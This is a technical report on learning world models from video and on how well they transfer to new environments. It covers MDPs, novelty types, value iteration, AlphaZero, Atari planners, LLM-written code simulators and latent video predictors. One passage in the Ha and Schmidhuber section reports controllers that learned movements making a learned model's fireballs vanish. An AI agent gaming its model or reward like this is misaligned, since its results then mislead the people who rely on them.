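# Learning world models from raw video, and whether they transfer to new environments

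## World models, the true MDP and kinds of novelty

A world model is a learned model that predicts what an environment will do next, usually in response to an agent's actions. The environment may be a video game, a physics simulator or a real kitchen. The agent is whatever chooses the actions, such as a game-playing program, a robot or a car. With a good enough model, an agent can compare possible actions by predicting their results and carry out only the best one. The idea is older than deep learning. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites an early formulation by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who gave a controller an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions. David Ha and Schmidhuber revived the idea with neural networks in 2018 and showed that an agent could train entirely inside a learned simulation.

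The world models in this report learn from video frames. Unlike a chess program, which starts with the rules of chess, they are not given the environment's rules or its hidden state, and often have no record of the actions that produced the video. How close a video-trained model can come to a planner that has the true rules depends heavily on what has changed since training. Describing those changes exactly requires an example and some notation.

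### A key, a door and the true rules

The example is a small game on a grid. The agent starts in one room, the goal square is in another, and a locked yellow door separates them. The agent has five commands: up, down, left, right and wait. A yellow key and a blue key lie on the floor, and the agent picks up a key by walking onto it. The agent can pass through the door only if it holds the yellow key; the blue key does nothing. Reaching the goal earns one point and ends the game. The design is similar to KeyDoor, a game that Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026) used in *Scaling to Adapt* to test world models that learn from images.

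A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a complete description of such a game. It consists of:

- a set of states S, where a state contains everything about the present moment that matters for what happens next;
- a set of actions A;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward r(s, a), the number of points the agent earns at each step;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward for every step of delay.

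*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) adds a probability distribution over starting states. RL is reinforcement learning, or machine learning by trial and error. In the example game, a state is the agent's square plus a yes or no for each of the two keys, so a map with 100 open squares has at most 400 states. With five commands, the table of transition probabilities has up to 2,000 rows, but the rules that generate it fit on a page.

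Every probability in that table is 0 or 1, but probabilities can also fall in between. In the key-and-door game in *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* (2026), an agent that picks up the key has a 0.05 chance of dropping it onto a neighbouring square.

An environment is Markov if the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. A reward function can easily break this condition by accident. MiniGrid, a widely used toolkit for grid games, gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed) at the goal, according to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026). The picture of the grid does not show the step count, so two identical positions can earn different rewards. *Topological Experience Replay* (2022) rejects this reward as invalid for a fully observable MDP and replaces it with a penalty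 of 1 for every step and a large bonus at the goal.

A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward the agent can expect from there on: V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]. Suppose γ is 0.95 and the shortest route, by way of the yellow key, takes 20 moves. Under the best policy, the agent earns its point on the twentieth move, so the starting state has a value of 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.38. If the floor is slippery, so that one move in ten fails and leaves the agent where it stood, the best policy and the picture stay the same, but the value drops to about 0.34.

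An agent that has the true MDP needs no data, because it can compute a good policy from the table by planning. Without the MDP, it has to learn from experience, which it can do in two broad ways. In model-free learning, the agent adjusts its policy, or its estimates of value, directly from the rewards it receives. In model-based learning, it estimates how the environment responds to actions, then uses that estimate to compare actions or to generate simulated experience for practice. This learned estimate is the world model.

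### From rules to frames

A 64-by-64-pixel colour frame of the game consists of 12,288 numbers, three for each pixel. These numbers represent one of 400 states, but the frame does not include the rules, the score or a record of the buttons pressed.

A frame may not even contain the whole state. KeyDoor draws a badge in the corner of the image for each key the agent holds. Without the badge, a frame could look the same whether the agent is carrying a key or has lost it. Other versions of the game hide more. In the one described in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, the agent receives only the five-by-five patch of grid in front of it. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, formalizes this situation by adding to the MDP a set of observations and a function that turns states into observations. An agent in a POMDP has to work from its history, hₜ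 = (o₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which is everything it has observed and done. From the history it can form a belief, a probability for each state it might be in.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines an action-conditioned world model over exactly these quantities:

p_θ(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

This is a probability distribution over the next observation, given the history and the next action, where θ denotes the learned weights. Many systems predict a compressed latent state instead of the frame itself. Zidan and colleagues report that researchers in model-based reinforcement learning often use "world model" to mean a learned transition function together with a reward predictor, while others apply the term to almost any general-purpose simulator. Zhu's formula has no reward in it, so a model could predict every frame of the key-and-door game perfectly and still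 give an agent no reason to go through the door.

The mismatch between rules and pixels also makes prediction scores hard to interpret. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals a player has to discover. Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) found in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* that copying the previous frame predicts 98.8% of the benchmark's cells correctly, because most cells do not change between turns. In the example game, the step through the door changes a few dozen pixels once per game, so a model can get that step wrong every time and still have an excellent average score.

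### Three sources of data

Live interaction is the richest source of data. The agent presses a button, records the result, and can choose its next action to test what it is unsure about, for instance by walking into the door without a key. But Zhu points out that trial and error in the physical world is slow, costly and sometimes dangerous, and that many real situations do not allow a reset.

Recorded video with actions contains the same kind of entry (history, action, next frame), but somebody else chose the actions. If every recorded player fetched the yellow key before going near the door, the video never shows the door staying shut when a player reaches it. Training on that video therefore doesn't penalise a model for wrongly predicting what a player without the key would see.

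Action-free video contains only frames. It is by far the most plentiful class of data, since it includes most video on the internet. It directly supports the model p_θ(oₜ₊₁ | o₀, …, oₜ), which omits actions and, as Zhu notes, implicitly averages over whatever the people in the video did. Suppose seven in ten players turned right at a junction. The best possible predictor then assigns 70% probability to a frame with the agent one square to the right. This correctly forecasts what players do, but planning requires predicting what the left button would do, which the model does not provide. Methods that infer a stand-in for the missing actions can recover part of this information.

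### Seven kinds of novelty

"A new environment" can mean different things. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treats a game as a family of MDPs. A setting that stays fixed throughout each episode determines which MDP the agent faces, and the agent trains on some settings and is tested on others. The setting can alter the starting state, the transitions, the reward or the way the state turns into an image. In the key-and-door game, this gives the following kinds of change.

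| Novelty | In the key-and-door game | What changes formally | Visible in the first frame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Somebody has repainted the grey walls blue | The function from states to images | Yes |
| Layout | The walls, keys and door are in other places | The map and the starting state | Yes |
| Combination of familiar rules | Some training levels had a wind blowing the agent south, others had rows that block sideways moves; this level has both | Transition probabilities | No |
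| Parameter | The floor is slippery and one move in ten fails | Transition probabilities | No |
| Unseen rule | The blue key opens the yellow door, and the yellow key no longer does | Transition probabilities | No |
| Controls | The "up" button moves the agent left | What the actions do, or which actions exist | No |
| Goal | The point now comes from carrying the blue key back to the start | Reward | No |

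Some of these borders depend on the training data. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (Gangloff and Hůla, 2026) shows this with Sudoku-like puzzles. One rule requires each number in row 6 to be three more than the number in the same column of row 1, counting in a cycle of six. The model never trained on that rule, but it did train on rows 1 and 6 with offsets of one and two, and on an offset of three between other rows. When the puzzles combined trained rules in new ways, the model solved 99% of them if it received the rules as symbols and 95% if it received two solved examples instead. When the rules had parts that never occurred together in training, the examples still helped, but the symbols made the model do worse than it did with no information about the rules. Unseen rules therefore vary in difficulty, and a test result means little without an account of what the training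 levels had in common with the test.

Even when the rules have not changed, as in the first two rows of the table, whether a model can reuse the rules it has learned depends on how it represents what it observes. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) trained two model-based learners in one room of a four-room grid, then measured one-step prediction error in the other rooms, which had the same rules of movement. When the input was the agent's global position and direction, errors grew in the unseen rooms, especially for positions far outside the training range. When the input was the distance to nearby obstacles, errors stayed much more stable. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because coordinates do not show where the walls are in a new room. The distance input is also a favourable case, since it was chosen to be less sensitive to shifts in position. A mixture of the two inputs, which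 Mesbah and Wu consider closer to real observations, produced results in between.

An agent can also miss a change of rules if the change doesn't make it fail. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) adds eleven changes to MiniGrid and sorts them by their effect on the shortest solution. Some lengthen it (the door now needs two keys), some leave it the same length (a different key works), and some shorten it (the door no longer needs a key). In the last case, an agent may go on fetching the key forever, because its old policy still works and it has no failure to learn from.

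Controls and goals fit the scheme less neatly. Both Kirk and colleagues and Balloch and colleagues assume a fixed set of actions, which allows a button to acquire a new meaning but leaves out a controller with two extra buttons. A new goal changes nothing in p_θ(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ), so in principle the world model carries over whole, but the agent needs some indication of what now earns the point. (If the goal square merely moves and remains visible, that is a new layout.)

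Published tests have not covered these kinds of novelty evenly. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 76% varied the starting state, which includes layouts, and only 35% varied the dynamics, the rules by which states and actions lead to new states. Only one environment varied the dynamics alone. Rearranging a map is easier than building a simulator with adjustable rules. So, at least until that survey, most evidence about generalisation came from changes an agent could see.

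### What one frame cannot reveal

Take two versions of the game with identical images. In version A the yellow key opens the door, and in version B the blue one does. The agent stands at the door holding the yellow key and presses "right". In A it walks through, and in B it stays put. A world model that has only this frame and this action receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same forecast in both. The best forecast available is an average over the versions e that fit the frame o:

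p(o′ | o, a) = Σₑ p(e | o) · p(o′ | o, a, e)

If the training levels were split evenly between the two versions, the correct prediction is a 50% chance that the door opens, and more levels would only make that estimate more precise. If they were all version A, the model will predict an open door with near certainty and be wrong in B. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), which uses the same switch from a yellow to a blue key, observes that an agent must experience such a novelty to become aware of it.

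This limit differs from ordinary lack of training. Ghosh and colleagues describe a robot that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. A map at the entrance shows where they are, but a robot that has trained in only a few zoos will misread some new maps. The task is then partially observed in effect, and the best the robot can do is act well on average across all the MDPs consistent with its training data. That may mean ignoring the map and looking through the windows, which works 95% of the time. Training in more zoos would solve this problem, but training on more levels of the key-and-door game would not help, because the frame doesn't contain the missing information. The limit applies only to changes that don't show in the image. Repainted walls and new layouts are visible, and if every slippery floor in training had been pale blue, a model could learn to predict slipperiness from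 the colour.

Yan and colleagues measured something close to this limit in MechanismGrid, a companion to KeyDoor with hidden rules of movement. They trained models on single rules and tested them on unseen pairs of rules. Extra training helped mainly when the models had evidence about the new rules. As training computation increased roughly 5,000-fold, the accuracy of models given only the current frame and action rose from 30.5% to 34.6%. When the same models also received 256 recorded transitions from the new version of the game, accuracy rose from 30.5% to 69.1% over the same range.

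Zero-shot transfer means working in a novel environment with no further training and no trial interactions there. When a change is hidden, zero-shot performance has a limit that training cannot raise. The limit is strictest at the first frame, before the model has seen any evidence of the change. Kirk and colleagues still count a policy as zero-shot if it has a memory and adjusts within a single test episode, and one bump against the door is enough evidence to identify version B. Adaptation is the use of such evidence, whether by a model with fixed weights or by one that continues training. It raises further questions, such as how many observations a model needs and whether it has learned to use them. A planner that receives the true MDP of the new version avoids both the limit and these questions, because the table it receives already contains the change.

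## Planning when the true MDP is given

An agent that receives the true MDP has nothing left to learn about its environment, but it still has to work out what to do. The usual starting point is the Bellman optimality equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

Here V*(s) is the value of state s under the best policy. The expression in brackets is the value of taking action a and acting perfectly afterwards. It is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. The best action maximizes this expression. As Zhu notes, this splits the global problem of choosing a whole course of action into a sequence of local ones.

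V* appears on both sides of the equation, so it can't be computed just by evaluating the right-hand side. The simplest method is value iteration. It starts with a guess, usually zero for every state, and repeatedly uses the right-hand side to update every state's value until the values converge.

### A corridor solved by hand

In this example, a corridor forms a ring of five cells, labelled A, B, C, D and G in clockwise order. The agent can step clockwise or anticlockwise. Entering the goal, G, earns one point and ends the game. A wall blocks the direct step between A and G, and an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

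In the first sweep, stepping clockwise from D gives 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, and every other move in the ring gives 0. In the second sweep, the value of C becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because its neighbour D now has a value of 1. The values spread back from the goal by one cell per sweep.

| Sweep | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
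| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

A fifth sweep changes nothing, so these values satisfy the Bellman equation. The best action in every cell is to step clockwise.

Now somebody moves the wall to the gap between C and D. Three of the eight rows in the transition table change. Anticlockwise from A now leads to the goal and earns the point, while clockwise from C and anticlockwise from D are now blocked. The planner starts again from zero with the new table.

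| Sweep | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |

The best action in A, B and C is now anticlockwise. The planner found this without taking a step in the new corridor. An agent that had only memorised the old policy would walk from A to C and keep pushing against the wall.

Changes that don't show in a picture are no harder to plan for. If a slippery floor makes one move in ten fail, the value of D satisfies V = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × V, which gives about 0.989. Value iteration approaches that number (0.9, 0.981, 0.988) without reaching it exactly, but each sweep shrinks the largest remaining error to at most γ times its previous size. Swapping a key, reversing a button or changing the goal also only requires editing the table. The table for the key-and-door game is small enough that a computer can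 solve any version in well under a second.

### How AlphaZero searches

Value iteration has to visit every state, which rules it out for most interesting games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, puts the number of states at 10⁴⁷ for chess and 10⁷¹ for shogi (Japanese chess). At a billion states per second, one sweep through the states of chess would take 10³⁸ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe.

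A planner can instead examine only positions that might follow from the current one. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess, shogi and Go, works this way. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe it, a neural network takes in a position and outputs two things: a probability for each move, which serves as a first guess at which moves deserve attention, and an estimate of the final result between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to grow a tree of possible continuations. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move, and each simulation has four steps:

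1. Select. The simulation starts at the current position and follows moves already in the tree, at each point taking the move with the highest score. It stops on reaching a position that the tree doesn't yet contain.
2. Expand. The program adds that position to the tree, with a branch for each legal move.
3. Evaluate. The network estimates the value of the new position and the probabilities of its moves. If the game has ended there, the program uses the actual result instead.
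4. Back up. The program passes the value back along the path, updating the average value and visit count of every move on it. The sign flips at each level, because one player's gain is the other's loss.

The score in the first step balances moves that have done well against moves that the search has hardly tried. *OptionZero* (2025), which describes a later system in the same family, gives a simple form of it:

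Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the move's average value so far, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits, and c is a constant that sets how much to explore. Suppose c is 1 and a position has two legal moves. The search has tried the first move seven times, with an average value of 0.5 and a network probability of 0.6. It has tried the second twice, with an average of 0.4 and a probability of 0.4. The scores are 0.5 + 0.6 × 3/8 = 0.725 and 0.4 + 0.4 × 3/3 = 0.8, so the next simulation tries the second move even though its average is lower. If that simulation returns 0.1, the second move's average drops to 0.3 and its score to about 0.62, so the following simulation tries the first move again.

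In a match, AlphaZero plays the move its search visited most. In training, it plays against itself and uses the games to adjust the network's value estimates towards the actual results and its move probabilities towards the proportions of visits in the search. The improved network then makes later searches more efficient.

After nine hours of training and 44 million games of chess, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, winning 28 and drawing 72. Its network directed the search to a small number of promising lines, so it could do this while examining about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

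### What the rules supply, and what they don't

AlphaZero learned everything it knew about good play, but it learned none of the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced a successor called MuZero that learns its own model, lists where the search depends on them. Together with Silver and colleagues' account, this gives four items:

- Legal moves. The network assigns probabilities to 4,672 conceivable chess moves. The program sets the illegal ones to zero and rescales the rest.
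- Next states. Given a position and a move, the rules determine the next position exactly, however deep the search goes.
- Endings. The rules determine when a line of play is over, so the search doesn't continue past checkmate.
- Results. The rules determine who has won a finished game.

The rules also shape the network's input, which includes castling rights and the number of times a position has occurred.

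The division between simulator and network matters when the game changes. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and the networks are not interchangeable because a chess position is entered as 119 grids of numbers and a shogi position as 362. A smaller change, such as a ban on castling, would not affect the input format. The search would follow the new rule at once, because the simulator would no longer include castling among the legal moves. But the network would still have been trained on games with castling, so it might overrate positions where the king can no longer reach safety.

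An out-of-date network does more harm when there is less search. With unlimited simulations, this kind of tree search converges on the correct values, so an out-of-date network mainly slows the search. With a few hundred simulations per move, it can easily make AlphaZero lose games, particularly if it gives a newly strong move such a low probability that the search rarely tries it. AlphaZero's network may therefore need retraining for a new version of the game, even though its model of the rules transfers perfectly.

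### Atari games with the emulator as the model

Planners without a learned network avoid that problem. Atari 2600 games are a good test of them, since hundreds of different games run on the same simple console. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) built a research platform around an emulator, a program that reproduces the console in software. The complete state of a game includes just 128 bytes of memory, and the player has 18 joystick commands. The emulator can save and restore its exact state.

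Planning is possible because the emulator can save and restore the game's state. To compare "left" with "right", a planner saves the current state, tries "left" and plays on for a few simulated seconds, then restores the state and does the same with "right". It makes a move in the real game only after trying both. The planner doesn't need a written description of the rules, because the emulator applies them.

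Even with a perfect model, exhaustive search is infeasible. The console produces 60 frames per second, so looking one second ahead would take 18⁶⁰, or about 10⁷⁵, simulated steps. Bellemare and colleagues found that breadth-first search, which explores every sequence of moves in order of length, reached only about a third of a second ahead, even with a large computational budget. UCT, a tree search that runs more simulations on promising branches, worked better. In 49 of 55 games, at least one of the two methods beat all their learning agents and simple baselines. Each decision took around 15 seconds and covered five frames, so a five-minute game required about 15 hours of computation.

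In *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play*, Guo, Singh and colleagues (2014) compared UCT with DQN, then the best real-time learning agent. Their UCT planner simulated 10,000 sequences of up to 300 steps for most decisions. It outscored DQN in all seven games they tried, though both were close to the maximum score in Pong. But the planner took seconds to choose each action, while a network with DQN's design took 0.0001 seconds.

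*Classical Planning with Simulators* (Lipovetzky, Ramirez and Geffner, 2015) used a simpler method, iterated width. Its basic version, IW(1), is a breadth-first search that discards a state unless at least one of the Atari's 128 memory bytes has a value that byte has not had before in that search. Each byte has 256 possible values and each state has up to 18 actions, so the search generates at most 128 × 256 × 18 = 589,824 states, instead of a number that grows exponentially with depth. This pruning let the planner look 6 to 22 seconds ahead in most games.

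| Game | DQN | UCT (Guo and colleagues) | IW(1) (Lipovetzky and colleagues) | IW(1), seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 7,233 | 9,108 | 23 |
| Breakout | 168 | 406 | 384 | 4 |
| Enduro | 470 | 788 | 500 | 66 |
| Pong | 20 | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Q*bert | 1,952 | 18,850 | 3,705 | 11 |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 3,257 | 14,272 | 25 |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 2,354 | 2,877 | 21 |

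The two planners had different search budgets and test conditions, so the table compares each with DQN more reliably than it compares them with each other. IW(1) beat the UCT scores from Bellemare and colleagues in 31 of 54 games and did worse in 19. Freeway, in which a chicken has to cross a busy road, shows why. The chicken must move up for at least 240 frames before it scores, and UCT's random simulations almost never do that, so UCT scored 0 while IW(1) scored 31.

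These results are relevant to new environments because one algorithm played dozens of games without training on any of them, and switching games only required loading another ROM file.

Unlike a planner that has the simulator, an agent that sees only the screen can't read the console's memory or rewind the game. The planner in *Planning with Pixels in (Almost) Real Time* (Bandres, Bonet and Geffner, 2018) judged novelty by patterns of colour on the screen instead of memory bytes, but still called the simulator to find out what each action would do. Its best version matched or beat a human player in 25 of 49 games with half a second per decision, and in 37 with 32 seconds. In many games it also outscored the earlier planner that read the memory. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a simulator to experiment in, which a video-trained world model has to replace.

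Guo and colleagues removed the need for a simulator during play by recording 800 games played by the UCT planner and training a network to choose the same actions from the last four frames. The network played in real time and averaged 11,574 on Q*bert, far above DQN but below the planner. In Seaquest, a submarine earns a large bonus for bringing six divers to the surface, which takes longer than the planner could look ahead. The planner therefore did not deliberately rescue divers, and the network trained on its games did not either. Such a network is a policy for one game, so a new game would require new planning and training.

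### When the written rules are wrong

A planner needs an accurate MDP to produce a good policy. If the wall in the corridor is moved but the transition table is not updated, value iteration will produce a policy that moves clockwise into the new wall, and further sweeps will not correct it.

The reward can be wrong too, even when the transitions are perfect. Many Atari games don't deduct points for losing a life. Lipovetzky and colleagues observed that their planners hardly avoided death until they were down to the last one, when their play noticeably improved. Bandres and colleagues added a large penalty for dying, and the number of games in which their half-second planner at least equalled the human rose from 19 to 22. (A further change, which made the search take account of the score, brought it to 25.)

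Correct simulators already exist for chess and Atari, but not for most environments, and writing one by hand for every new situation is slow. Several groups have therefore used language models to write simulators.

### Language models that write the rules as code

A code world model is a program, usually in Python, that implements the rules of an environment. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists the functions such a program needs for a game: one applies an action and returns the next state, one returns the legal actions, and others give the current player, the rewards and what each player can observe. AlphaZero takes much the same information from the rules of chess. If the code is correct, a tree search can use it without further training.

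Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, tested the approach on ten two-player games, four of which they invented so that no language model could have seen them in training. For each game, the system received a written description of the rules and records of five games between random players. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, wrote a first version of the code. The system then tested whether the code, given the state and action from each recorded move, produced the recorded result. It sent any failure back to Gemini with the error message, and repeated this until the code passed every test or the budget ran out. A tree search then used the code to choose moves, running 1,000 simulations for each one.

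In the five games without hidden information, including an invented variant of chess, Gemini produced correct code every time. A planner using this code was about as strong as an identical planner using the true game code, and it beat Gemini choosing moves directly. The generated code could therefore replace the true MDP in an unfamiliar game with no visible loss of strength. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) had already reached a similar conclusion on 18 reinforcement-learning environments, provided that the code was accurate.

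Card games are harder because the planner must also infer the cards it can't see. Lehrach and colleagues had Gemini write a second program that reconstructs a plausible history of the game, including hidden cards, from what one player has observed. In the easier version of the test, the five recorded games revealed the hidden cards afterwards, and the planner matched or beat Gemini in four of the five games tested. Gin rummy has complicated scoring, and even after 500 calls to Gemini, the program for it predicted only about three-quarters of unseen transitions correctly. The planner still beat Gemini at gin rummy, mainly because Gemini played it very badly. When the records left out the hidden cards, the reconstructions were less accurate, but the planner remained competitive with Gemini.

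Lehrach and colleagues' system stops correcting its code once the code passes tests from five random games, but passing them does not guarantee that the code is right. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports that high accuracy on randomly played games does not show that a code model is good enough to play with. For example, the code might leave out a rule that matters in one move out of 10,000. It would still be 99.99% accurate, and five random games would probably never expose the error, but a competent opponent might steer towards the position where the rule matters. This criticism applies less to Lehrach and colleagues' results than to their test procedure, because they also measured accuracy on games that included skilled players and then had the planners play full matches.

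To handle a new set of rules, these systems need a new description, a few recorded games and a new program, but no change to the language model's weights. In the key-and-door game, "the blue key opens the yellow door" is a one-line edit. However, the description supplies much of the information the systems need, and the recorded games already list states, legal actions and rewards as symbols. Raw video comes with neither the description nor the symbols. Lehrach and colleagues name games with visual interfaces as future work.

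## Predicting future frames through a compressed state

A planner with an Atari emulator can find out exactly what a joystick command will do, but a model that learns from video has to estimate the result from recorded frames. Oh and colleagues (2015) were among the first to attempt this over long stretches of play, in *Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games*. For each of five games, they recorded about 500,000 frames of a DQN agent playing, forcing it to act at random 30% of the time. They then trained a network to predict the next frame from the previous frames and the action.

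The main version of their network worked in three stages. The first turned the last four frames into a list of 2,048 numbers. The second combined this list with the player's action by multiplication, so that "left" and "right" changed the list in different ways. The third turned the altered list back into a full-colour picture. To predict further ahead, the program fed each predicted frame back in as input, along with the next action, producing a chain of predictions called a rollout. The rollouts stayed realistic for 30 to 500 steps, depending on the game. More than 250 steps into a rollout of Freeway, the network correctly predicted that the chicken would jump from the top of the screen back to the bottom.

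Training minimised the squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and real pixel values. Missing a small object hardly changes this average, so training did little to correct such mistakes, and the network had trouble with the bullets in Space Invaders. A version that received no actions shows the same problem. It couldn't predict where the player's character would go, but its error was not much higher, except in Seaquest. When DQN had to play from predicted frames instead of real ones, however, it scored much better with the network that received actions.

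### A compressor, a predictor and a controller

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, split the problem into three parts and trained them one after another.

The compressor is a variational autoencoder, which has two networks. An encoder turns a 64-by-64 colour frame (12,288 numbers) into a latent vector z of 32 numbers, and a decoder reconstructs an approximation of the frame from z. Training penalises differences between the original and reconstructed frames. It also keeps the distribution of z close to a standard bell curve, which limits how much information z can carry.

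The predictor is a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the past, h, and updates it at every step. It outputs a probability distribution over the next latent vector:

P(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ)

The distribution is a mixture of five bell curves, so it can represent distinct possibilities, such as a monster shooting or holding its fire.

The controller chooses the action with a single linear formula, aₜ = W[zₜ, hₜ] + b. In a car-racing game, z has 32 numbers, h has 256, and there are three controls (steering, accelerator and brake). The controller therefore has only 288 × 3 + 3 = 867 parameters, while the compressor and predictor together have almost 4.8 million.

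Ha and Schmidhuber trained the compressor and predictor on 10,000 recordings of random driving, then adjusted the controller in the real game. The game generates a new track for every trial. Over 100 trials, the controller averaged 906 points, just above the 900 needed to solve the game. A controller given z but not the predictor's summary h wobbled, missed sharp corners and averaged 632.

In a second experiment, the controller trained entirely inside a learned model of a Doom scenario in which the player has to dodge fireballs. For this game, the predictor also estimated whether the player would die. In the real game, the controller survived for an average of 1,092 steps, well above the 750 needed to solve the task.

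This result depended on temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of the sampled predictions. At a very low temperature, the monsters in the model never fired. The controller survived for 2,086 of a possible 2,100 steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than random play. In early trials, controllers had also found ways of moving that made the model's fireballs vanish. Adding randomness made such errors harder to exploit, though too much made the simulated game too hard to learn from.

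### The recurrent state-space model

Ha and Schmidhuber's compressor learned to reconstruct frames without any information about what the predictor or controller would need. In *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018), Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues trained compression and prediction together. Their agent, PlaNet, used a new design called the recurrent state-space model, which later became the basis of the first three generations of the Dreamer agent.

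The model's state has a deterministic part, h, and a random part, z. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the version in DreamerV3, the third generation. With o for the observed frame, its main components are:

- memory: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- predicted state: ẑₜ ~ p(zₜ | hₜ)
- observed state: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ)
- redrawn frame: ôₜ ~ p(oₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
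- predicted reward: r̂ₜ ~ p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

A further component predicts whether the episode continues.

In the key-and-door game, h can carry the fact that the agent picked up the yellow key ten steps ago, and z can carry what the new frame shows, such as whether the door has opened. While the agent is playing, a real frame arrives at each step and the model computes z from it using q. In a rollout there is no frame, so the model samples z from its own prediction p instead, and it can continue this way without generating any images.

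The deterministic and random parts of the state each make up for a weakness in the other. A purely deterministic model produces one future for each sequence of actions, even when several are possible, and a planner can easily exploit its mistakes. A purely random model must resample its whole state at every step, so it tends to lose information over time. PlaNet's tests on six simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, supported having both parts, and the agent did not learn at all without the random one.

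PlaNet's training loss, with the reward term written out, is:

L = Σₜ { −ln p(oₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) + KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ] }

averaged over states z drawn from q. The first term is the reconstruction loss. With the usual bell-curve assumption, it amounts to the squared pixel error. The second is the same for rewards. The third keeps predicted and observed states close. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(z) ln[q(z)/p(z)], which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they separate.

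Suppose the frame makes it certain that the door has opened. If the model had predicted this with probability 0.99, the divergence is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. With a predicted probability of 0.5, the divergence is 0.69, and with 0.01, it is 4.6. The divergence is therefore far larger for a confident mistake than for an uncertain prediction.

The model can reduce this third term in two ways. It can improve its predictions, or it can make z less informative, since a state that records nothing about the door is easy to predict. DreamerV3 handles these two effects separately:

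L_dyn = max(1, KL[ sg(q) ‖ p ])
L_rep = max(1, KL[ q ‖ sg(p) ])
L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

"sg" (stop-gradient) means that training treats the quantity in brackets as fixed. L_dyn therefore moves the prediction towards the observed state, while L_rep moves the observed state towards the prediction with a tenth of the weight. L_pred contains the reconstruction, reward and continuation losses. The "max(1, …)" switches off both divergence terms once the divergence is below 1, so that training then reduces only L_pred, which helps keep information in the state.

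The balance determines which details the compressed state keeps. Hafner and colleagues note that complex 3D scenes contain a lot of irrelevant detail and call for more pressure to simplify. In a game with a static background, a few pixels may decide the result, so less pressure is better. DreamerV3's combination worked with the same settings across more than 150 tasks.

### Frames as tokens

A second family of models uses the same method as language models, which predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) applied this method to Atari with an agent called IRIS. Its encoder computes a vector for each of 16 positions in a 64-by-64 frame, then replaces each vector with the closest entry in a learned vocabulary of 512 tokens. Each token takes 9 bits, so the frame shrinks from 98,304 bits to 144.

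A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then predicts the tokens of the next frame in order:

p(token k of frame t+1 | all tokens and actions up to time t, tokens 1 to k−1 of frame t+1)

Each token depends on those already chosen, which helps the model produce one consistent future when several are possible. From a KungFuMaster frame showing only the player, IRIS generated different numbers and types of enemies in different rollouts. After training on 120 games of Pong, it reproduced a test sequence pixel for pixel when given the first two frames and the player's actions.

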